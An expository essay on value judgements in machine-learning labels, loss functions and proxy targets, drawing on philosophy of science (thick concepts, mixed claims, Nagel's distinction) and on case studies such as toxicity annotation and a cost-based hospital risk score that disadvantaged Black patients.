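# Value Judgements in Machine-Learning Labels and Loss Functions

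## What labels and loss functions are, and what "neutral" could mean

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs that find patterns in data and use them to make predictions, without a programmer writing out the rule for each case. In supervised learning, one of its main branches, the program learns from examples that come with recorded answers, called labels. The label might be whether a bank's past loan applicant repaid, a radiologist's verdict on a hospital scan, or a reader's judgement that a comment on an online forum is toxic or harmless. The resulting program, called a model, is useful if it gives good answers on cases that nobody has labelled. Whoever builds it must also choose a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each wrong prediction is.

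Many practitioners regard the result as a product of data and mathematics, free of anyone's values, a view that *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a common misconception. The dispute is hard to settle while "neutral" has several meanings, because a label can be neutral in one sense and partisan in another.

### Training on labels

Suppose a forum wants to filter toxic comments. Its staff collect *n* comments. For each comment *i* they have a numerical description of the text, $x_i$, and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and for each comment it returns a number $f(x_i)$ between 0 and 1. The loss function *L* compares that number with the label. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, begin with the obvious candidate,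 the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. They then replace it with the squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$. Training means searching for the parameters that make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Textbooks call this average the training loss or empirical risk. If three comments have labels 1, 0 and 0, and the model returns 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the squared losses are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and their average is about 0.047. In gradient descent, the computer works out which small change to the parameters would lower the average fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many times. The zero-one loss is hard to use with this method because a tiny change to the parameters usually doesn't change the number of mistakes, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust them.

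If someone changes the third label from 0 to 1, the loss for the model's output of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to 0.81, the average loss rises to about 0.31, and training pushes the output for that comment up instead of down. The formula has no term for whether a label is right. It also contains two decisions that are easy to miss. Every comment counts equally, and a missed insult (label 1, output 0) adds the same loss as a harmless comment wrongly flagged (label 0, output 1). The forum may have reasons to weigh those mistakes differently, which is a case of what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

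A model can have a low training loss and still be poor. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares training to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be chosen. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on those. But the test labels usually come from the same people and procedure as the training labels, so a model that reproduces the errors in those labels scores well.

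### Ground truth

Engineers call the labels that count as correct the "ground truth". The phrase comes from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation in this sense dates from 1965, but he found uses from January and February 1964 in papers on aerial reconnaissance in the archive of the US Central Intelligence Agency. One contains a request for hourly weather reports from the day before the flight, photographs of the target and an analysis of all exposed materials in the area. Ground truth was what people found by going to the site, and it was used to check what the instrument in the air had recorded.

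Even there, the word "truth" was too strong. In a 1972 NASA report that Woodhouse quotes, Roger Hoffer complained that errors in collection sometimes made the ground truth false, and he preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse suggests "accepted reference value", a term from measurement standards, which in practice means a value from a method with much less uncertainty than the one under test. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) points out that errors in the reference data can make a classification's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy.

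In machine learning, the phrase "ground truth" no longer implies a site visit. Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020) observe in *Ground truth to fake geographies* that it refers to the output values supplied for training and testing, "obtained by any means". Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, stresses in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) that people deliberately build these sets of inputs and target outputs. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that making any ground truth involves choices that could have gone otherwise and is "therefore subjective".

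That last step does not follow. In one of their own examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the investigators merged the types into 5 coarser ones, a newly trained model reached 92%. Their choice of types changed the score, but it does not make the terrain at a given spot a matter of opinion once the types are fixed. People also chose the Celsius scale, and a temperature reading on it can still be correct or incorrect. A defender of neutral labels can accept that people construct every dataset and still hold that some labels are plainly factual.

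### Four meanings of "neutral"

The defender has in mind a label that records a fact independent of anyone's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates the idea with a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature is the same for both. Duarte and colleagues use labels of this kind to train a model to distinguish electrons from protons by the energy each leaves in a detector. The training examples come from a simulator, so each label records which particle the simulator was set to produce, regardless of what any physicist thinks.

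A second meaning is that other competent people would reach the same label. Agreement and fact often go together, but either can occur without the other. Whether a tumour is malignant does not depend on what a radiologist thinks, yet radiologists disagree about the same image, and the same radiologist may give a different verdict on a second reading. A catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, which Högberg and colleagues also discuss, is an example of the opposite case. A crater counted as fresh only if the archive held one image of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. Anyone who applies that rule to the same archive should get the same list, but some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no earlier image of the spot existed.

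In a third sense, a neutral label presupposes no non-epistemic value. Epistemic values serve truth, and include accuracy, explanatory power and coherence with what is already known. Researchers need them. For example, someone who fits a curve to data has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler curve. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, prudential or aesthetic. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should keep these out of gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Hardly anyone wants to keep them out of the choice of a research problem or the use of the results. By analogy, the forum may decide on moral grounds to look for toxic comments, and the labels can still be neutral if marking a particular comment only involves gathering evidence.

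The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that the two kinds of value can be separated so cleanly, since a preference for simplicity, for example, can have political effects. If she is right, value-freedom is harder to achieve than its defenders suppose. Clear cases are enough here, though, and a well-known mushroom dataset contains one. It labels mushrooms edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Where the guide listed the edibility as unknown, the compiler labelled the mushroom poisonous. That is sensible for someone deciding what to eat. But the label on those mushrooms reflects a preference for caution, which is a prudential value, and later users cannot tell which mushrooms they are.

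People can also agree completely on a label that is not value-free. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence, with the slur masked, that calls for a group to be excluded from society. The paper treats it as hate speech so overt that it leaves no room for a second view. Annotators who mark it as hate speech are still condemning it.

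Finally, "neutral" may mean even-handed between parties, like a referee. The label "contains a word from this list of slurs" is factual, anyone can check it, and applying it takes no moral judgement. But members of some groups use the slurs aimed at them in a friendly way among themselves, and a filter trained on this label would delete their conversations along with the abuse. Conversely, a panel with equal numbers from two rival parties could vote on which campaign advertisements are unfair. The procedure would be even-handed, but the verdicts would be value judgements, and another panel might vote otherwise. Even-handedness is itself a moral and political value, so designing labels to secure it is not value-free.

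### Toxic as a thick concept

The comment filter is a harder case than the particle detector because "toxic" is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. The term goes back to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Someone who calls an act selfish is normally criticising it, but is also saying that the agent put herself first. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts, since they evaluate but describe very little.

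Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity since 2017 and closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Rude" is a standard example in the philosophical literature on thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* recounts an argument by Philippa Foot that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by showing lack of respect must also grant that it is rude, so a description by itself yields an evaluation. The usual reply is a comparison with words like "lewd": one can accept that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, and the same should hold for "rude". If the evaluation can be separated from the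 description, an annotator could label only the descriptive part and leave the condemning to others. If it cannot, even "rude comments are more common at night" is what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, an empirical claim with a variable whose definition presupposes a value judgement.

Whether people leave a discussion, the other half of Jigsaw's definition, can be observed. But in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude that the definition treats this as a property of the text when it depends on the reader. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic posts evidently keep some readers there. They also found that the instructions to annotators differed from the published definition, which requires both rudeness and a likely departure. Under the instructions,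 either one was enough.

### Subjectivity, disagreement and unreliability

Subjectivity is a property of the question. Khurana and colleagues call a task subjective when it has several plausible labels and no single valid one. Disagreement is a pattern in the answers, and it can arise over matters of fact, as with the tumour, so differing labels do not by themselves show that a task is subjective. Unreliability is a failing in how someone answers, for instance when an annotator's attention drifts or the same person labels the same comment differently a week later.

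None of these implies the others. Ten friends with the same sense of humour may all find a joke harmless, but whether it is harmless is still subjective. One person may hold a steady opinion on a matter of taste. Some disagreement comes from missing information. Khurana and colleagues mention a threat to "take out" someone or something described by a word that could mean a woman or a dog. More context would settle that case, but not whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech, because its meaning is already clear and people disagree about whether boomers count as a target.

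### One comment, ten annotators

Suppose ten annotators judge one of the forum's comments, which mocks a social group. Each says whether the comment is toxic and rates its severity from 0 to 10.

| Annotators | Members of the group the comment mocks? | Is it toxic? | Severity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | No | No | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Four | Yes | Yes | 9, 9, 10, 10 |

The numbers are invented, but a divide along these lines is realistic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of a participant rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times higher for those who identified as LGBTQ+, other factors being equal. The panel is also realistic, since each of the about two million comments in the Civil Comments collection went to at least ten annotators. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023),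 the recorded value is the fraction who said yes, so the forum's comment would get 0.4. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), which uses the same collection, labelled any comment with a score below 0.5 "non-toxic".

It is a fact that four of these ten people answered "toxic", and anyone can check the count without taking a view about mockery. The statement "This comment is not toxic" does not become factual or free of such a view just because it is derived from that count. If the forum had happened to recruit six members of the mocked group and four outsiders, and they had answered along the same lines, the label would have been "toxic". Whether the procedure is even-handed depends on which parties are compared. Each annotator has one vote, but the people the comment mocks lose whenever they are a minority of the panel.

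## Whether a label can be free of value judgements

The German sociologist Max Weber argued for a value-free social science, but he accepted that values play a part in it. Reality is too large to study whole, so social scientists pick out the parts that matter in the light of some value, which Weber called value-relevance. He objected only to social scientists approving or disapproving, as scientists, of what they study. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel, who discusses Weber in *The Structure of Science* (1961), thought value-relevance was harmless and not unique to social science. A physiologist studies how the body keeps its temperature constant because people take an interest in such things, but that interest doesn't affect how good her evidence is. Hammersley (2017) also defends Weber's position as mostly sound and attributes its unpopularity to misconceptions. If values influenced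 only the choice of what to study, the forum's reasons for wanting a comment filter would not make its labels value judgements.

Thick concepts such as "cruel" raise a different difficulty, because the value is part of the description. Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, calls this an "entanglement" of fact and value. Leo Strauss, a political philosopher whom Nagel quotes, had already considered a social scientist who avoids the word "cruel". The scientist could describe everything that people visibly do in a concentration camp, and even their motives, but any sensible reader would see that the acts were cruel, and the description would read as bitter satire.

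Value judgements are easier to overlook in words that sound medical. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses Bell's term "descriptive masquerade" for such cases and gives the example of "obesity", which people treat as a neutral description although it carries judgements about discipline and worth.

### Mixed claims

Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, turns this observation about words into a test for claims. A hypothesis is mixed if and only if it meets two conditions:

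1. It states an empirical relation, causal or statistical.
2. The definition of at least one variable in it rests on a value judgement (moral, political, prudential or aesthetic) about what that variable is.

One of her examples is the finding that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as good functioning, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. A psychologist who chooses one of these definitions takes a view about what it is for a life to go well. One who follows her research programme's inherited procedure relies on the view its founders took.

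A label on a single comment doesn't express a relation, so strictly the definition does not cover it. But Alexandrova also allows for mixed measures, and a trained model does embody a relation. The forum's filter amounts to the hypothesis that comments with certain wording are probably toxic. If "toxic" means rude or disrespectful, the hypothesis is mixed, because defining the word that way requires a view on how people ought to treat each other in conversation.

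Whether the label "healthy" contains a value judgement depends on how it is defined. *Making Intelligence* (2022) classes health as a thick concept, because calling an organism healthy both describes its condition and rates how desirable that condition is. The World Health Organization's 1946 definition requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, which is plainly a value judgement, and few patients would meet it. In a collection of scans, however, "healthy" may mean only that a biopsy found no cancer. That variable does not obviously include a value judgement, though the word is misleading because the patient may have heart failure.

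The digit labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, fall outside the definition. A label of 7 records which numeral somebody wrote, not how well they wrote it. Choosing the label doesn't require a view about what is good, fair, prudent or beautiful, even though numerals are human conventions and some scrawls could be a 1 or a 7.

A mixed variable limits what a study can find. Alexandrova points out that a purely hedonic measure cannot identify a tortured artist's life as going well, however warmly the artist endorses it. A filter built on "rude" will likewise miss a toxic comment that is polite. Mixed claims are not necessarily matters of opinion. Some philosophers hold that moral judgements are true or false whatever anyone thinks, and Alexandrova leaves that open. If that view is right, "this comment is toxic" could state a fact independent of opinion and still presuppose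 a moral value.

She also separates mixed claims from six other ways in which values enter research, all of which could occur at the forum. Its staff value knowledge enough to collect data. They study abuse because they think it important, and they protect annotators from too much distressing material. They may let political values decide between models that fit the data equally well, or demand more evidence before deleting a comment than before keeping it. A dishonest employee might fake labels to please the management. None of these is necessary or sufficient for "toxic" to be a mixed variable.

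Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, denies that mixed claims are special. He argues that researchers who define well-being as life satisfaction are choosing to study one phenomenon and leave happiness aside, and that philosophers already recognised that values help set the research agenda. He is right that the definition sets the agenda, but a result need not depend on a value that does only that. The forum may count slurs because it dislikes them, but its report that, say, 3% of comments contain a listed slur does not depend on the dislike. If it instead reports that 3% of comments are toxic, the value judgement is part of the report.

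### Nagel's defence

Nagel answered Strauss by distinguishing two things that people call value judgements. An *appraising* judgement approves or disapproves of something in the light of an ideal. A *characterising* judgement estimates how far some recognised type is present in a given case. (Alexandrova and Peters write "estimating" for the latter, but "characterizing" is Nagel's own label.)

His example is anaemia. An investigator who concludes that an animal is anaemic has compared its red blood cell count with a normal count, which is a little vague because it varies with things like age and altitude. She may also consider anaemia undesirable and be sorry that the animal has it, but her conclusion doesn't require this. However, nobody can consistently deplore an animal's anaemia without being able to establish independently that the animal is anaemic.

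Someone who labels handwritten digits makes a characterising judgement in this sense when they compare a scrawl with a standard 7. The distinction also explains how someone can label moral content without taking a moral position. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), annotators marked both thick and thin moral language in online comments. An annotator can record that a comment condemns somebody as selfish while disagreeing with the comment.

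Nagel agreed that many apparently factual descriptions in social science are a type of value judgement, that "cruel" and "deceitful" normally express disapproval, and that separating the description from the judgement is often not worth the trouble. But he regarded these as practical difficulties and thought that physicists faced them too, since someone who calls a pump inefficient is also criticising it. He concluded only that an ethically neutral social science is not impossible in principle.

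Franco relates arguments of this kind to noncognitivism, the doctrine that value judgements express emotions or commands and do not describe anything. Nagel's distinction does not depend on this doctrine. Whether anaemia is bad might be an objective question, but it would still be a different question from whether this animal has it.

Nagel's example is weak on where the normal number comes from. If it is the average for the species, it need not involve a value judgement. If somebody set it at the point below which the animal starts to suffer, it does involve one, though the investigator who applies the limit need not make that judgement again. So Nagel shows that people can apply a standard neutrally, but not that the standard itself is neutral.

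### Adding a condition

An obvious remedy is to mention the standard. The logical empiricists, a movement that wanted philosophy to be as exact as science, had taken this line. O'Neill and Uebel (2008) explain that they barred unconditional value judgements from social science but accepted conditional ones, which state that a certain means leads to a certain end and are therefore open to testing. Alexandrova puts Nagel's view into a similar form. For a thick concept *T*, an operationalisation *O* and an empirical finding *C*, scientists may investigate:

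*If T is operationalised as O, then C.*

They may not investigate the same claim about *T* without the condition. The forum's label would become "toxic as guideline G defines it". People who find G prudish can accept that label, much as an atheist can agree that a dish is kosher.

Peters observes that Nagel did not tell scientists to write this way, and Nagel's text supports him. Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, thinks the advice is a fair extension of Nagel's argument. He thinks scientists should state such conditions, but that doing so does not make their work value-free. Suppose an economist measures class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it predicts savings. If she states that condition, a colleague who defines class by occupation will know that her result may not hold under his definition, but she still had to choose a definition herself.

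Alexandrova's general complaint is also that the conditional only moves the value judgement to the choice of *O*, which somebody still has to make. She rejects three ways a follower of Nagel might make that choice neutrally, all of which Peters defends.

One way to keep researchers' values out of a label such as "rude" is to use the definition of the community under study. Alexandrova objects that people disagree even within a community, and that any proposal for resolving their disagreement is itself normative. Peters replies that researchers could use a common definition or the majority's, or report how many people endorse each one, without bringing in their own values. Reporting the spread of opinion meets the objection, provided that the report names the population. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluating AI models, comparing the values in their outputs with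 recorded distributions of human values rather than with an approved answer. Adopting the majority's definition does not meet the objection, because majority rule is only one way to resolve a disagreement. Researchers could instead give extra weight to the people who get insulted, and choosing between these rules is a normative choice even if they leave out their own opinions about rudeness.

A follower of Nagel could instead study the variable under every existing definition. Alexandrova answers that well-being has far more definitions than the three used in psychology, since some traditions identify it with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Nobody can study them all, and selecting some means judging which are more plausible. Peters replies that a researcher may pick a definition simply because nobody has explored it yet, which is an epistemic reason. Even if values do guide the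 selection, Nagel already allowed them to guide the choice of what to study.

Novelty alone is not enough reason to choose a definition, because nobody has studied toxicity defined as containing the letter q either. Alexandrova (2017) makes a similar point in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*. The psychologist Martin Seligman said that his field describes what people do and does not prescribe, and she answers that deciding which emotions might be relevant to well-being is not a neutral choice. Peters can still call that value-relevance, and he is right about research, because a team that publishes comments labelled under G is not committed to G being right. But a forum has to run its filter on some definition, and it presumably prefers G because G picks out the comments it ought to remove.

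The remaining proposal is that scientists establish the facts while philosophers or democratic bodies settle the definitions. Alexandrova objects, first, that value questions keep coming up during research. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must decide what counts as authentic, and those who study children must distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. Second, the division wastes what scientists have learnt about values from facts. Developmental psychologists regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans. Her other example, from Elizabeth Anderson's *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, is research on divorce. Some scholars came to see divorce as an opportunity for growth as well as a loss because they knew its consequences.

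Peters replies that philosophers and legislators who ignored such knowledge would be doing their job badly. This answers the complaint about waste, but not the complaint that value questions recur. Alexandrova does not press the second complaint on practical grounds, since a laboratory could employ an ethicist to deal with the questions as they arise.

For labels, recurrence is the more serious problem. If G borrows the word "rude" from Jigsaw's definition, the annotator still has to make a moral judgement about whether a particular joke is rude, which a list of banned words would not require. Holroyd reports a general version of this worry from Ludwig, that a definition of one contested term uses other contested terms, which also need definitions. He answers that researchers should remove value judgements where they can, just as a law against theft is worth having even though burglaries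 continue. That is a good reason to write guidelines, but it implies that "toxic as G defines it" may still contain a value judgement.

### Separating the description from the evaluation

The conditional defence would be complete if somebody could restate "rude" in purely descriptive terms and write that into G. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for thick concepts in general. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, think that thick concepts reduce to thin ones plus a description. On their analysis, to call an act courageous is roughly to call it good because it involves risking harm for a good end. An annotator who set aside the verdict that the act is good, and labelled only the rest, would still have to judge whether the end is good. The analysis can therefore be correct without giving annotators a value-free task.

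Putnam denies that the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" can be separated from the evaluative part. "Causes great suffering" can't replace "cruel", because surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel, while a person can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To see which acts count as cruel, one has to understand what people object to in them. Charles Taylor thinks that even the phrases "descriptive meaning" and "evaluative meaning" are misleading, because they suggest contents that one could spell out in statements of logical equivalence. He sees description and evaluation as two connected aspects of how people use a word.

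How people learn such words may also count against the reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* cites Rosalind Hursthouse's remark that even toddlers can know what it takes to be kind to a brother. That fits badly with the idea that "kind" gets its force from a prior understanding of "good" or "right".

In discussing how machines might reason about morality, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that anyone who wants to spell out a thick concept has to assume that its descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. Supervised learning does not require anyone to spell the concept out. A classifier can flag new rude comments without sharing anyone's moral outlook. This is only limited evidence that the description can be separated from the evaluation, because the classifier learned from the verdicts of people who do have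 a moral outlook, and developers may have to go back to such people for more labels when users invent a new kind of insult. Training also does not produce a description that anyone could copy into G.

A developer can test whether a particular guideline requires value judgements without settling the general dispute. If an annotator who understands the guideline but sees nothing wrong with rudeness would give the same labels as everybody else, applying it requires no value judgement. A list of banned words easily passes this test. The label "rude" may pass when applied to a string of obscenities aimed at another user, but probably not when applied to a sarcastic remark about somebody's religion.

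### Keeping the condition attached

Even a fully descriptive guideline protects a label only as long as users know about it. Alexandrova calls the failure to notice the value judgements behind a result *inattention*. She recalls a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant that evaluation simply means cost–benefit analysis, treating a contestable definition as the meaning of the word.

The conditions attached to a judgement are more easily lost in a dataset than in an article, because a label is often a single word or number in a file. The mushroom data doesn't distinguish species known to be poisonous from those labelled "poisonous" because their edibility was unknown. With Perspective API, even the label "toxic as Jigsaw defines it" would not settle which standard the labels followed, since the published definition and the annotators' instructions differed. *Measuring the Machine* describes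 the same fault in many AI benchmarks from roughly 2018 to 2023, which contain norms about what a model ought to output but are presented by their makers as neutral measures.

Sometimes nobody states a condition. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a hiring manager who asks a language model which applicant is the most qualified. "Most qualified" could mean the most productive, the best leader or the best fit for the team. The model may use one reading and return a name, as though the question had a ground truth.

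Suppose the condition does stay attached. The user still has to accept it before acting on the label, as becomes clear when one writes out the reasoning behind a deletion:

1. If "toxic" means what G says, this comment is toxic.
2. The forum should remove whatever G counts as toxic.
3. So the forum should remove this comment.

At best, the label supplies the first line. The second is an appraisal, which no number of labelled comments can establish. Alexandrova uses the term *imposition* for cases where researchers bring in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For instance, eminent economists have proposed measuring a nation's well-being by the balance of positive and negative emotions alone, but citizens may reasonably care about trust or justice as well.

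Peters believes that the conditional form also prevents imposition, because scientists who never call one definition the best cannot force it on anybody. He adds that a small elite working only with an obscure definition might deserve moral criticism, but that its results could still be objective. This is a good defence of a journal article but not of an automatic filter, which removes comments in line with the second premise whether or not anyone has asserted it. A member whose post disappears is subject to G without having agreed to it. The conditional keeps the label neutral, but the deletion has to be defended on other grounds, and Alexandrova's own proposal, a set of rules for open scrutiny of value assumptions, would have to apply there.

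### From "constructed" to "value-laden"

The argument so far has depended on what particular labels mean. Högberg and colleagues point out that people construct all ground truths. If this showed that labels depend on values, the conclusion would apply to every label, and there would be no need to examine what each one means.

MNIST is one example. Its makers shrank the images of digits from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s had few resources, and thousands of classifiers since then work only on the smaller images. The makers could have chosen differently, their choice has had effects for decades, and their reason was partly practical, so in a loose sense a non-epistemic value influenced it. That value, saving computing resources, helped determine the size of the images, but it is not part of what makes a digit a seven, so the label 7 does not presuppose it.

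Other choices are mistakes by purely epistemic standards. Högberg and colleagues cite openly available MRI data whose makers had processed the scans in undocumented ways. The processing made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected data. Better documentation would have helped users whatever their moral or political views.

A more careful version of the argument adds a premise about consequences. When the evidence leaves several reasonable options open and those options affect people differently, whoever chooses ought to consider the effects, which requires a value judgement. This is persuasive and applies to many decisions about datasets, though not to choices that make no difference to anything people care about. But it concerns the responsibilities of a dataset's makers and doesn't show that the labels contain an evaluation. The argument applies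 to the mushroom compiler, whose caution determined how much evidence of edibility the labels required but wasn't part of the definition of "poisonous". In Alexandrova's classification, this is inductive risk, not a mixed claim.

Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further than Högberg and colleagues and posits that the true target does not objectively exist in the world as something universally accessible. Yang allows that one can adopt this stance even when a target physically exists, for example when a developer has no prior idea of what it is. The stance is therefore a working assumption, which may be useful, rather than a discovery about labels. In the paper's practical test, a model marks bicycle lanes in photographs of streets, and Yang takes the position of a non-expert for whom the true lanes do not exist. But not knowing where a lane runs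 is no reason to think it doesn't exist. People designate and paint bicycle lanes, so the lanes are entirely human constructions, but a label can still put the edge of one in the wrong place.

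## Choosing the outcome to predict and the categories to record

Often the outcome that matters is not in the records. A hospital wants to know which patients will need the most care next year, but its database has no column for need. It has bills, diagnoses and test results, and somebody has to pick one of them as the target. Statisticians call this target a proxy, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of one that can't be observed. The concept it stands for, here health need, is the construct, and the rule that turns the construct into a column of numbers is its operationalisation.

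Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that people bring concepts into machine learning from the start, when they formulate the problem and decide what data to collect. The paper is replying to some scientists and journalists who expect machine learning to let data "speak for themselves", without any theory. Choosing a proxy, for example, can bring in a debatable assumption even when the proxy is entirely factual. Two accountants who disagree about how hospitals should treat the poor will record the same figure for a patient's bill, but they may not agree that the bill shows how much care the patient needs.

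### Health costs and health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Outside researchers seldom see how such software works, but this team had its inputs, scores and predicted label, along with the patients' later health records.

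The sample came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the past year, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

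Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers simulated the effect on places in the programme by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

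The label caused the gap. The developers had trained the software to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and by that standard it was hardly biased at all. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* the outcome, a score treats the two groups alike when

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With cost as *Y*, this roughly holds. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. With the number of chronic conditions as *Y*, it fails. Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and unequal treatment in the clinic. A more accurate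 model of cost would reproduce the gap more accurately.

They then trained three models of their own with the same inputs and method, changing only the label. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
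| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences were at most 4.4 percentage points, while the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled. A developer who compared only predictive performance would have had little warning of that change. The doctors did not correct much either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

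The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the inputs and training procedure but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting cost had some justification, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten leading algorithms. But programmes like this do not reduce costs overall. They work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, so avoidable cost would have been a better target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. In the sample,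 Black patients made 4.3 outpatient visits a year and White patients made 4.9, so the count may understate how much sicker the Black patients were.

### Arrests and clicks

More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores for defendants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial wants to know whether that person will commit another crime, but court databases record arrests. Arrests are a poor substitute because many crimes go undetected, the intensity of policing varies, and police arrest members of some groups more often than members of others who offend at the same rate, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026).

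Suppose that courts release 1,000 defendants in each of two districts and that 200 in each district reoffend. Police re-arrest 100 of the reoffenders in the first district and 50 in the second. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will give defendants an average risk of 10% in the first district and 5% in the second, though they are equally likely to reoffend. Testing the model on more re-arrest records will not reveal the error. Obermeyer's team could compare cost with blood tests, but an independent record of offending is much harder to find.

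Social media companies face a similar problem when they try to show content that users value. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. This relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which people show by what they do, rather than stated preferences, which they report when asked.

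Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether engagement and user satisfaction agree. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of them. For comparison, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and hostility to political opponents, described how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

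The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and they left users feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). By the usual conventions, the effect on anger is medium-sized and the others are small, but these effects are for an average user's first ten tweets. GPT-4 also rated the tweets' content, with similar results.

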